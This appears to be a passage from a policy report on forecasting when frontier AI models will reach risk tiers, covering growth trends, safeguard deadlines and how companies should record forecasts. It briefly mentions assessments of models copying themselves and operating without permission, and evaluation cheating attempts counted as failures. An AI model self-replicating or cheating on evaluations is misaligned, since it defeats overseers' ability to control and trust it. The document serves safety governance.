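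This is less reassuring than it seems, because the threshold depends on an old estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows 6x a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025, and research inputs still grow 3x, the return to research rises to 1.63 and the threshold falls to about 9%. At 10x a year, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, it falls to about 7%. But research inputs have probably also grown faster than 3x, which pushes the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The available data do not clearly show whether the leading companies are above or below the threshold.

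A loop below the threshold can still shorten doubling times while companies keep adding compute and staff. Doubling the pace, which is close to what METR found inside Anthropic, would cut the middle doubling time in the example to about 65 days and move the central date from January 2028 to July 2027. If the company gave this a 20% chance and kept its other assumptions, the chance that its October 2027 model is above the tier would rise from 31% to 45%. METR's 89-day figure may already include some of the speed-up, so a company that adopts the faster rate should not also give that figure more weight for the same reason.

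Progress could also speed up gradually. If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, and the first takes T days, then n doublings take

t = T × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

With T at 131 days and r at 0.9, three doublings take 355 days instead of 393, and six take 614 instead of 786. A slight acceleration therefore changes the dates of distant tiers much more than those of near ones. The formula is unsuitable for projecting many doublings ahead, because it implies that infinitely many would fit into 1,310 days.

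Progress could also slow down. Companies may run short of compute for experiments or of easy improvements to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code against a benchmark, from broad ones, and think an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term. Hacking, where success is easy to check, is closer to the narrow kind, so a company might reasonably put more weight on faster growth in its estimate for cyber than in its estimate for manipulation.

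The AI research tier in METR's example can serve as a warning for the other tiers, because past doubling times are a poor guide once AI has more than doubled the speed of researchers. Staff surveys alone cannot reliably detect this. In one influential 2025 study, AI actually slowed software developers down, and Cunningham and colleagues would prefer randomised trials. If a trial shows a doubling, the company should recalculate the dates for all its tiers without waiting for the next yearly review.

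## Which forecasts can support which safety decisions

A company's forecast of when its models will reach the next risk tier may be good enough for one safety decision and far too weak for another, because mistakes have worse consequences in some decisions than in others.

### What a wrong forecast costs

| Decision | If the forecast date is too early | If the forecast date is too late |
|---|---|---|
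| Schedule an extra evaluation | Some wasted staff time and computing | The company discovers the new ability at its next regular test |
| Start security work early | Money spent before the company needs the protection | The company must hold its model back or run it without enough protection |
| Set a safety margin | Restrictions on a model that was safe enough | Users push a released model over the risk limit |
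| Justify that a risk is acceptable | A delayed release | Harm to the public, which the company may be unable to undo |

Even a weak forecast is enough to justify an extra evaluation, because the Code already requires lighter tests throughout a model's life and adding one more takes little effort. A forecast used to justify a release has to meet a much higher standard, since the people harmed by a mistake did not choose to rely on the forecast.

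### Six tests of a forecast

A provider or the AI Office can check any forecast with six questions:

- **Openness:** Can outsiders get the data and repeat the calculation?
- **Backtests:** Would the method have predicted results that are already known?
- **Stability:** How far does the forecast move if the analyst fits it to a different period?
- **Distance:** How far is the target beyond anything that evaluators have measured reliably?
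- **Relevance:** Does the indicator measure an ability that matters for this particular risk?
- **Independence:** Did someone with an interest in a late date choose the data or the method?

The table applies five of the tests to the forecasts discussed so far. The distance test depends mainly on how far ahead the forecast looks, so it comes after the table.

| Forecast | Openness | Backtests | Stability | Relevance | Independence |
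|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good, though outsiders estimate many values | Growth fairly steady since 2010 | Good | Low for specific abilities | Good |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Fair | Poor: later estimates are far above 3x a year | Poor | Low, except for who else could build a model | Good |
| Benchmark scores | Good | Mixed: small errors in normal periods, large ones when progress speeds up | Fair | High if the test covers the risk | Fair: developers report many scores themselves |
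| Time horizons | Fair: results are public, most tasks private | Poor: the March 2025 trend was too slow | Poor | High for hacking, lower for other risks | Fair: evaluators need the developer's cooperation |
| Expert panels | Good | Poor on AI test results | Poor: Metaculus dates moved by decades in a few years | High if the question is specific | Good, unless the providers are the panel |

Relevance should come first. The openness and stability of the compute trend, for example, cannot make up for its low relevance to specific abilities.

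Instability matters more for longer-range forecasts. In the next table, two analysts start from the same value but use different growth rates, both given earlier. The last three columns show how far apart their forecasts are.

| Forecast | Slower and faster rate | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4x and 6x a year | 1.2x | 1.5x | 3.4x |
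| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x and 16x a year | 2.3x | 5.3x | about 150x |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 8 and 15 points a year | 3.5 points | 7 points | 21 points |
| Time horizons | Doubling every 196 and 89 days | 2.2x | 4.7x | about 105x |

The comparison makes compute look slightly more predictable than it is, because the two growth rates for compute are the ends of one confidence interval, while the rates for the other trends come from different periods or methods. Even so, a three-year forecast of time horizons that could be wrong by a factor of 100 is not a sound basis for spending money. It also extends far beyond 16 hours, the longest horizon METR can measure reliably. With a doubling time of 131 days, an eight-hour horizon would grow to about 2,600 hours in three years, which is more than a year of full-time work.

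The next table gives the most demanding use each forecast can reasonably support. "Test" means scheduling an extra evaluation, "prepare" means starting security work, and "margin" means helping to set a safety margin. "Scenario" means a company can use the forecast to think through what might happen but should not commit much money based on it.

| Forecast | 6 months | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
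| Training compute | Prepare | Prepare | Scenario |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Test | Test | Scenario |
| Benchmark scores | Margin, if the test is relevant and not saturated | Prepare | Scenario |
| Time horizons | Margin, for hacking | Prepare | Scenario |
| Expert panels | Test | Test | Scenario |

These ratings are judgements, and a company with better evidence could defend different ones. For example, if a panel has usually predicted capabilities later than they arrived, an early date from that panel deserves more attention than a late one. No forecast in the table, even a six-month one, is enough by itself to justify a release.

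### How early to be ready

A simple rule can turn a probability distribution into a deadline for safeguards. Let r be the date when the company's safeguards will be ready, and let F(r) be the probability that it has a model above the tier before then. Let c_early be the loss for each month that the safeguards are ready before the model, and c_late the loss for each month that they are late.

Suppose the company considers postponing r by one month. If the model has not arrived, it saves c_early. If the model has arrived, it pays an extra c_late. Postponing is worthwhile until the expected saving equals the expected loss:

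c_early × (1 − F(r)) = c_late × F(r)

Solving for F(r) gives

F(r) = c_early / (c_early + c_late)

If each month of being late is nine times as bad as each month of being early, F(r) is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The company should therefore aim to be ready by the date when there is a 10% chance that the model has overtaken its safeguards. This is a standard result from the newsvendor problem in inventory planning, in which a newspaper seller weighs the cost of unsold copies against the cost of running out.

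In the worked example, the company finishes a model every April and October and wants to be ready for its 64-hour hacking tier. The table assigns a penalty of 1 for each month it is ready early and 9 for each month it is late.

| Safeguards ready by | Chance that the model comes first | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 0% | 12.4 |
| October 2027 | 0% | 6.4 |
| April 2028 | 31% | 19.1 |
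| October 2028 | 69% | 54.4 |

The chance of having such a model jumps from almost nothing to 31% when the October 2027 model finishes training. This passes the rule's 10% threshold, so the security upgrade has to be finished by October 2027. If the upgrade takes nine months, work has to begin by 1 January 2027. A company that aimed for the central estimate of January 2028 would start almost four months later and have a 31% chance of being too late.

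Under the same rule, a company would start the work as soon as the chance of reaching the tier before the work is finished rises to 10%.

October 2027 remains the best date in the table even if the ratio is not exactly nine, as long as a late month is at least 2.2 times as bad as an early one. But a company that counted only its own losses might use a ratio of two, accept a 33% chance of being late and wait until April 2028. Early safeguards cost the company money, while much of the harm from late ones falls on other people. The AI Office would therefore learn a lot by asking for the ratio as well as the date.

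The rule also assumes that losses grow by the same amount each month, that the company can express them in the same unit, and that it cares only about the average outcome. Model theft breaks the first assumption, because one successful attack is enough and the company can't get the weights back. The company could reasonably use a much higher ratio for security than for, say, filters it can switch on in a week.

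The assumption most likely to fail is that the probabilities are right. Suppose a company describes its uncertainty with a bell curve centred on late January 2028. The 10% date is in late August 2027 if the standard deviation is four months, and in March 2027 if it is eight. A company that used four months when eight was right would plan to be ready five months too late. Backtests help because they show how wide the distribution should have been.

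### Setting a safety margin from a forecast

Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents such as the Code require.

The safety margin for a released model mainly has to cover gains from better prompts, better tools and any further training the company plans. A forecast of the industry's progress is usually the wrong starting point for setting it, because most of this progress comes from new models. How much growth to allow for depends on the time until the next full assessment.

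Suppose a company measures an eight-hour horizon and has set its limit at 64 hours. It thinks its tests may have missed up to two-thirds of the model's ability, a factor of three. Better tools could as much as double the horizon before the next assessment, and the company's past assessments have been too low by up to a factor of 1.5. Multiplying the measured horizon by all three factors gives 8 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 72 hours, which is over the limit.

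The company could object that all three are unlikely to happen together. If they are independent, it can combine their logarithms in the standard way, by taking the square root of the sum of the squares. The combined factor is then 3.9 instead of 9, and the upper estimate is 31 hours. Whether the same evidence puts the model safely under the limit or over it therefore depends on how the company combines the factors, and few readers of a Model Report would notice that choice.

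The errors are probably not independent, because tools often reveal an ability that the tests missed. But multiplying everything may count the same hidden ability twice. A company that cannot separate these errors should probably use the higher figure until it has tested the model with better tools.

### When slow progress is offered as reassurance

If a forecast of fast progress raises the probability of danger next year, a forecast of slow progress must lower it. Someone who accepts only the alarming forecasts is not treating them as evidence. The common view that a forecast can justify acting earlier but cannot show that a model is safe is therefore too strong as a claim about evidence.

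With a ratio of nine to one, a 15% chance of reaching a tier is enough reason to have safeguards ready. Reassurance requires a well-supported claim that the chance is very small, which depends on the tail of the distribution, where forecasts are least reliable. For test results, the record of both METR's horizons and the expert panels also gives more reason to doubt late dates than early ones.

A forecast of slow progress also cannot show whether the current model already has a dangerous ability that the tests missed, or whether the model's filters work.

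METR used a forecast as reassurance in November 2025, when it assessed whether OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed risks from AI automating AI research or from models copying themselves and operating without permission. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Based on an aggressive extrapolation over the next six months, it concluded that further development would pose low risk from those two dangers if trends held.

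This is about as careful as such a claim can be. METR limited it to six months and two dangers, and assumed a fast rate of growth. It also compared the horizon with other benchmark scores, manually scored tasks and its own impressions of the model. It warned that it could not rule out significant breaks in the trend.

The 89-day doubling time that METR published two months later allows a rough check. At that rate, 2 hours 42 minutes grows to about 11 hours in six months, and the upper limit of 350 minutes grows to about 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, after only three months. OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol came out at 11.3 hours in June, close to the six-month figure, although METR did not consider that measurement robust. The extrapolation held up reasonably well for the company it concerned and badly for the industry. (METR had also enlarged its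 task suite in the meantime, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.)

A longer horizon does not by itself make METR's conclusion about risk wrong, but it shows why such reassurance needs an expiry date and a condition that ends it early. Where its Model Report lists the conditions that would undo its case for release, a company could state that the argument expires after six months, or sooner if any developer's model passes a stated horizon.

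METR has since planned to use extrapolation as one of several kinds of evidence. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes regular assessments of loss-of-control risk that would also draw on real-world impacts, capability tests and information requested from companies. Each assessment would cover a whole company instead of one model, which suits a forecast better because a trend is measured across a series of models.

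### Numbers under deep uncertainty

Some critics doubt that numerical forecasts belong in this kind of analysis. To assign probabilities, an analyst needs a list of possible outcomes. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that no such list exists for advanced AI. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and mainly estimate how often a new drug causes it. With AI, some of the most serious harms may be ones that nobody has imagined.

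People tend to assume that the worst event they know of is the worst that can happen, which Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Trend lines have a similar weakness because they extend only the abilities that evaluators chose to measure.

Carpenter and colleagues would still use numerical estimates. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group, such as insurance underwriters, estimate the probability and cost of each. The groups would repeat the exercise so that fewer disasters remain unimagined. The US government already does something like this for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, an event that has never happened.

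Their mathematical model shows what an analyst misses by considering only events that have occurred. Suppose a type of disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost €10 billion, so the expected loss is €200 million a year. If the analyst has only a 25% chance of thinking of it, the estimate will on average be €150 million too low. The result assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average, which a sceptic would dispute because underwriters can't check their estimates against disasters that never occur.

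The objection applies more to forecasts of harm than to forecasts of dates. The arrival of a model with a 64-hour hacking horizon is a well-defined event, and a company can check whether its forecast was right. Such a model's effects on society are much less clear, so a scenario may be more useful than a probability for describing them. A company could sensibly forecast the date with numbers and use scenarios to decide which abilities deserve a tier.

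Recital (g) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supports the precautionary reply that a company should act even if it can't calculate the risk. That is a good answer to a company that wants to wait for certainty, but it doesn't settle how much precaution is enough, because people can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any model. If the loss from being late is infinite in the planning rule, the acceptable chance of being late is 0%, so the company would have to build every safeguard at once and could never release anything.

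Carpenter and colleagues warn against this kind of rule, arguing that an exercise that ends with the destruction of the world should not by itself lead to the strictest possible regulation. They also consider estimates that are too high. Sceptical underwriters can assign a low probability to a frightening but implausible story. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the process can produce a false alarm that a less systematic analyst would have avoided. The model's favourable result depends on assuming that underwriters make smaller errors about larger disasters, and the paper has no data to support that assumption.

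Forecasts can cause costly overreaction. In its scenario for 2025, the AI Futures Project predicted faster progress than occurred, so a company that prepared for those dates would have spent money too soon. The planning rule deliberately accepts that kind of error. A company that is ready by its 10% date should expect to be early nine times out of ten, so an early safeguard doesn't show that the forecast was bad.

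Companies that game a forecast usually make the date later. A company that wants more time can choose the 196-day doubling time over the 89-day one and truthfully say that its forecast uses METR's data. The best protection is to fix the method before the result is known and to require a reason for every change. The AI Office could also ask for the date calculated from the fastest published rate, alongside the company's own.

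### Safeguards that tighten automatically

If companies can adjust a forecast to suit themselves, one remedy is to take the decision away from them. Some developers already stop a release if tests show a dangerous capability, while others require stronger safeguards at each higher capability level. The Code requires companies to describe the safeguards they would need at each level. All these measures respond to measured capabilities, so protection can come too late if safeguards take months to build.

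Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes tying safeguards to the speed of progress as well. The proposal is based on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, which requires banks to hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. It covers models that companies use internally and would begin as a voluntary pilot.

The central measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR):

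ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the industry's leading system. In Mehta's example, an internal research agent has a C of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, an A of 0.70 and an R of 0.15, so its ECAR (C × A × R) is 3.15 × 10^25. That is below the strictest level, which starts at an illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The resulting upper estimate, 6.4 × 10^25, determines the level, so the strictest level applies. The agent loses write access to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, and the company may not give it more users or tools.

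Using the upper estimate is a good idea for any forecast under the Code, because it gives companies a reason to disclose information. A company that discloses more gets a narrower range and may avoid the strictest controls.

A second measure, the Capability Surge Index, would track the growth of total ECAR across the most important developers, along with dangerous test results and how fast benchmark scores rise. Requirements would tighten when the index rises quickly and relax in calmer periods. Mehta's abstract describes this as automatic, but in the detailed proposal a government coordinator would keep the final say and have to explain its decision publicly with reference to the index.

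The formula has weaknesses that would matter for a fully automatic rule. Effective compute normally includes algorithmic progress, the least stable of the trends compared above. A and R are also measured relative to the industry leader. Suppose, for simplicity, that A were a model's time horizon divided by the longest in the industry. A model with 14 hours, where the leader has 20, would score 0.70. If the leader then reached 80 hours, the score would fall to 0.175 and the model's ECAR would drop by three-quarters, although the model could do as much damage as before. If every model's horizon grew fourfold, no score would change, and the increase in autonomy could affect ECAR only through its other two inputs.

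Relaxing the requirements is also questionable, because a slowdown makes the next tier less urgent but does not make existing models less dangerous. Mehta may be right that rules that loosen in calm periods are more likely to survive changes of government. Even so, a slowdown should loosen only the requirements based on the pace of progress, such as how often a company tests its models, and not those based on what a model can already do.

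Banks have gamed similar formulas by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. Regulators now limit the benefit by requiring the result from a bank's own model to be at least 72.5% of the result from a standard calculation. Mehta recommends standard tables for A and R, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits. Mehta acknowledges that the ratios and levels could still look more rigorous than they are, and presents them as measures to test in pilot exercises. If the measures failed, nobody could repair the damage as a central bank can by lending to banks in a crisis.

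Suppose a company had used a simpler trigger, promising to bring its security work forward whenever the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the doubling time for AI hacking capabilities fell by a third. The fall from eight months to 4.7 months would have set off this trigger in February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends. A trigger based only on FrontierMath Tier 4 would have given a false signal, because scores on that test rose sharply while the broader index stayed close to its trend.

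An automatic rule therefore suits decisions where a false alarm does little harm, such as running an extra test or starting security work earlier. A company can write these decisions into its Framework now, with the 10% rule as the trigger. A named person should still have to explain any decision to block a release or remove a safeguard, although a rule could impose a temporary hold until that person has looked at the evidence.

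## Recording a forecast and its uncertainty

If a provider ties its safeguards to a forecast, it needs a written record of the question, data and method, so that it can't quietly change them once it knows the result. Providers have published little of what they have recorded so far.

### What providers have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the most direct evidence, because OpenAI describes it as the public summary of its Framework under the Code. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and still bases its own practice on its older Preparedness Framework. The summary contains no timeline estimate for any risk, whether as a date, a range or a probability.

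OpenAI provides some of what an estimate would need. It defines three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, but has not yet worked out tiers for harmful manipulation. It treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better tools and prompts. Its list of model-independent information includes external research, literature reviews and market analyses, but not forecasts.

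The summary does not state which tiers OpenAI's models have reached, so a reader has no starting point for a forecast. For cyber offence, the reader can infer the tier, because the third tier has almost the same wording as the Critical level that OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra reached in September. If Astra is in the third tier, the May document has no higher tier to forecast, although the Code requires at least one tier that the model under assessment has not reached. OpenAI would have to define a fourth tier before it could estimate when a model will reach it.

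Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Anthropic says in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that the framework serves SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The announcement lists risk tiers, safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response among the framework's contents, but does not mention timelines, which SB 53 does not require.

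Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) comes closer to a forecast. For each "critical capability level", roughly a high risk tier, Google sets a lower alert threshold, which should flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. Google calls the gap between the threshold and the level a safety buffer. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the threshold.

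The right size for the buffer depends on a growth rate:

alert threshold = capability level / 2^(time between assessments / doubling time)

For a level of 64 hours and assessments every six months, the alert threshold is about 24 hours if horizons double every 131 days and about 15 hours if they double every 89 days. Google's description of this process includes no growth rate, date or probability, so outsiders can't check whether the buffer is wide enough. Google also says it may wait until a model reaches a level to choose some safeguards, which is too late for any that take months to build.

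xAI used numbers in its framework of August 2025. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI's models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Both limits concern a model's willingness to misbehave instead of its ability, so no growth trend leads to a date. An earlier draft had included capability thresholds, which a company can forecast. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out, xAI removed them from the final version, and its Grok 4 model had already exceeded the draft thresholds for cyber offence.

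Stelling and colleagues also list Mistral among six companies that promised a framework at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and had not published one. Microsoft and Amazon made the same promise and published frameworks, but these scored only 13% and 16% for risk analysis, the area where a timeline estimate would fit most naturally.

None of this shows that a signatory has broken the Code, since the full estimates go to the AI Office. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the public versions as summaries, and a company can leave the date out of a summary. But because the full estimates are not published, only the AI Office can compare a provider's estimate with what happened.

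### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and Murray's team at SaferAI, the non-profit that also led the work on the cyber risk models, assessed the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and fall into four equally weighted groups. The team published its reasoning and the relevant quotations for each of the 780 scores. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than loose ones ("we may consider").

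| Provider | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% |

Risk analysis and evaluation covers thresholds, risk tolerance and the reasons for them. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would still score only 39% in this group, the lowest such score of the four groups. Companies therefore probably can't produce a good forecast record just by copying each other.

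The scores measure whether a company describes a practice, not whether the practice is sound or whether staff follow it. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%, and the team disclosed this conflict of interest. Some low scores partly reflect a different purpose. NVIDIA and Cohere, which scored 16% and 8%, emphasise risks in specific fields instead of focusing only on catastrophes, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

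The assessment is also out of date in places. It predates OpenAI's May 2026 document and covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is newer and grades nine companies. For safety frameworks, it gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI a D and Mistral an F. These grades are based on four indicators, compared with SaferAI's 65 criteria, so they can't show whether any company improved on its SaferAI score.

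Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without explaining why, and that outsiders can't tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company keeps a log of changes with reasons. OpenAI has since promised to publish such a log within 30 days of any material update. A company that moves a forecast date by two years should have to log the change and its reasons in the same way.

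### METR's template

METR included a section for timeline estimates in its example framework and kept the same fields when it revised the document in November 2025. For each systemic risk, the company fills in:

- the probability that it will develop a model above its highest tier so far within a stated number of months;
- the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date;
- a justification;
- the underlying assumptions;
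- the factors that make the estimate uncertain.

METR suggests drawing on pooled forecasts, surveys and other estimates from inside or outside the company. Percentiles are clearly better than a bare range such as "2027 to 2028", because a company needs the 10th percentile date to plan its safeguards.

The template falls short because two careful companies with identical evidence could enter dates two or three months apart. For the hypothetical company with the 64-hour hacking tier, the trend calculation gives July 2027, January 2028 and August 2028 as the three percentiles for reaching 64 hours. But METR's wording refers to developing models, and the company finishes a new model only every April and October. If the forecast is for when the company finishes a model that reaches 64 hours, the percentiles are October 2027, April 2028 and October 2028.

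Percentiles can also hide an important change. The company had considered a 20% chance that AI-assisted research would double the pace of progress. The table shows the probability that the company will have a model above 64 hours by each date, with and without that chance included.

| Training ends | Constant pace | With a 20% chance of double pace |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 0% | 0% |
| October 2027 | 31% | 45% |
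| April 2028 | 69% | 75% |
| October 2028 | 94% | 95% |
| April 2029 | 100% | 100% |

The three percentiles are the same in both columns, even though the chance of needing the safeguards by October 2027 has risen by almost half. A company that trains models at intervals should give the probability for each planned model and can leave the percentiles out.

The template has no place to record the version of the data, the methods the analysts rejected, the accuracy of earlier estimates, or the rule for deciding when a model has reached the tier. Elsewhere in the document, METR proposes that companies tell evaluators whether a model's abilities matched what trends and scaling laws predicted. That comparison also belongs beside the timeline estimate.

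METR does not consider its example state of the art, which is the standard the Code sets for a Framework. A company that fills in the blanks has made a reasonable start, but it can't show that its estimate is good enough by citing METR.

### What a fuller record would contain

The Code prescribes no layout for a timeline estimate. The fields below would let someone else repeat a forecast and judge it later.

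| Field | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Question and resolution rule | Nobody can score a forecast if the company decides afterwards what counts as reaching the tier |
| Data source, version and date | Evaluators correct and extend their data, so the same source can give a different answer a year later |
| Fitting period and alternatives tried | The choice of period moved the forecast date by 13 months in METR's data |
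| Measurement uncertainty | The company can reduce it by testing its current model better |
| Method uncertainty | Different periods and curves fit the same data about equally well |
| Trend-break uncertainty | A confidence interval around a fitted line leaves it out |
| Judgement adjustments and who made them | The company can check whether the adjustments helped |
| Conflicts of interest | A late date is often worth money to the company |
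| Revision triggers | The company can't ignore awkward news until the yearly review |
| Scores of earlier forecasts | Past errors show how wide the next range should be |

Statisticians call method uncertainty "model uncertainty", a confusing term when the subject is AI models. Separating it from the other two kinds of uncertainty has a precedent in nuclear safety, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes uncertainty about parameter values, about which model is right, and about what the analysis leaves out. For AI forecasts, a break in the trend belongs mostly to the last group.

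A company that merges all three sources of uncertainty into one wide range can't tell how to respond. If most of the width comes from measurement, the company should spend money on better tests. If it comes from a possible break in the trend, better tests of the current model will hardly help, and the company needs early warning signs instead.

A forecast that uses words such as "likely" or "unlikely" also needs a numerical probability. "We are unlikely to reach the next tier in 2027" could mean 5% to the forecaster and 40% to the engineer who schedules the security upgrade. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

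### The record for the 64-hour tier

The example below is for January 2027, when the company has just tested a model with an eight-hour hacking horizon. The inputs for the forecast come from the earlier calculation, and the administrative details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | When will we finish training a model with a 50% time horizon of at least 64 hours on our hacking tasks? |
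| Resolution rule | Our evaluators test each model within four weeks of the end of training, with the best available harness. Cheating attempts count as failures, and we report them separately. |
| Starting point | 8 hours, with a range of 4 to 24. Task suite version 3, tested in January 2027. |
| Growth data | METR, Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026. Cross-check: the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking, about 143 days. |
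| Fitting period | Since 2023, doubling every 131 days (weight 50%). |
| Alternatives | Since 2024, 89 days (25%). Since 2019, 196 days (25%). |
| Forecast before adjustment | 31% by October 2027, 69% by April 2028, 94% by October 2028. |
| Measurement uncertainty | Taken alone, it gives a 25% chance for October 2027. |
| Method uncertainty | Taken alone, it also gives 25%. The two together give 31%. |
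| Trend-break uncertainty | 20% chance that AI-assisted research doubles the pace. No allowance for a slowdown. |
| Judgement adjustment | The trend-break allowance raises the October 2027 figure to 45%. The head of forecasting decided on 20%. Two of five analysts preferred 10%, which would give 38%. |
| Conflicts of interest | All five analysts own company shares. They report to the head of security, and the product team could not edit the forecast. |
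| Revision triggers | A new model or harness; a measured horizon above 15 hours; a change in a data source; a change in the training schedule. |
| Earlier forecasts | In January 2026 we gave a 40% chance of reaching eight hours within a year. It happened. Brier score 0.36. |
| Decision it supports | Finish the security upgrade by October 2027. |

The entry on adjustments records the disagreement, which a single final figure would hide. Even the lower figure of 38% is well above the 10% at which the company's planning rule requires safeguards, so the dispute doesn't affect the decision. The missing allowance for a slowdown is a weakness, but a reviewer can see it in the record.

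The company can also estimate how better testing would change the forecast. If it narrowed the starting range from 4–24 hours to 6–12 hours and kept the same weights, the unadjusted chance for October 2027 would fall from 31% to 19%. Better tests are worth paying for, but the security upgrade would still have to be ready by then, so they don't justify delaying it.

The company treats the tier as reached once its tests can no longer rule that out. This is sensible for deciding on safeguards, but if the forecast were scored the same way, a precaution would count as a correct prediction. The resolution rule should therefore require separate records of whether the company applied the safeguards and whether tests showed a horizon of 64 hours. If no test can settle the second question, the forecast stays unresolved.

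### Scoring the forecast and its adjustment

If the tests settle the question, the company can calculate the Brier score for each of the three dates with an uncertain forecast and average the scores. The table compares the forecasts with and without the adjustment, depending on which model reaches the tier first.

| First model above 64 hours | Constant pace | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
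| April 2028 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| October 2028 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

A lower score is better, and the adjustment lowers it only if the October 2027 model is the first. The company would need many such comparisons to learn whether its head of forecasting has good judgement. The three dates count as little more than one observation because they all depend on a single event.

The company can learn faster by forecasting something that happens sooner. The final Code omits the intermediary milestones that were in earlier drafts, but a company can still set its own. With the middle inputs, the model due in April 2027 should have a horizon of about 13 hours. The slowest and fastest combinations of inputs give 5.5 and 48 hours. The company will have the result about three months after making the forecast, well before the October deadline.

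### When to revise the estimate

The yearly assessment of the Framework is too infrequent for updating a timeline estimate, because time horizons grow almost sevenfold in a year at the middle rate. The company should recalculate its timeline for each six-monthly Model Report.

A timeline estimate needs its own review schedule, because it could go out of date if the company reviews it only when updating the Model Report. Under its published rules, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer than one it has already assessed. These exceptions make sense for the risks of a model already on the market. But a timeline estimate can change while the current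 model stays the same, for instance because another developer finds a faster way to improve hacking skills or because the company brings forward its next training run.

A new model is the most informative reason to update a forecast. Suppose the April 2027 model reaches 20 hours instead of the expected 13. If the growth rates stay the same and the range shifts proportionally to 10 to 60 hours, the unadjusted chance that the October model passes 64 hours rises from 31% to 38%, and the adjusted chance rises from 45% to 50%. These increases are small because the original range already allowed for a result of 20 hours.

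When a source is corrected, the company should recalculate its forecast the same day, but it need not change its published estimate. METR's March 2026 correction to its curve fitting shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 131 to about 129 days, which moves the central date for the 64-hour tier by six days. The company should log the correction, the new result and its reason for not changing the estimate. If it had taken its starting horizon from METR's figures instead of its own tests, the correction could have moved the date by several weeks.

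To stop staff from debating every small change, the company could decide in advance to issue a new estimate whenever the probability for any planned model moves by at least five percentage points or the deadline for safeguards changes. Under this rule, the April result above would trigger a new estimate, but the METR correction would not. The company should keep old versions in the file so that it can score them later.

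### How an outsider could check it

The AI Office can check the most because it can see the whole Framework and request the records behind it. It could repeat the calculation, compare the forecast with the company's budget for the October training run, and look for methods the company tried and left out. It could also ask when the company wrote each entry, since a forecast written after the April test results is less useful than one written before them.

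Other reviewers need a public version. The company would not want competitors to learn its training schedule, but it could publish the question, the growth data, the weights and the probability for each half-year. Companies already redact safety documents in this way. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a public, redacted version of Anthropic's risk report of August 2026.

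To prove that it has not altered the confidential version, a company could also publish a cryptographic hash of the file on the day it approves the record. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string. When the AI Office or an auditor later receives the file, they can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. The company could still write two contradictory forecasts and reveal only the better one, so it should publish a numbered list of all its hashes.

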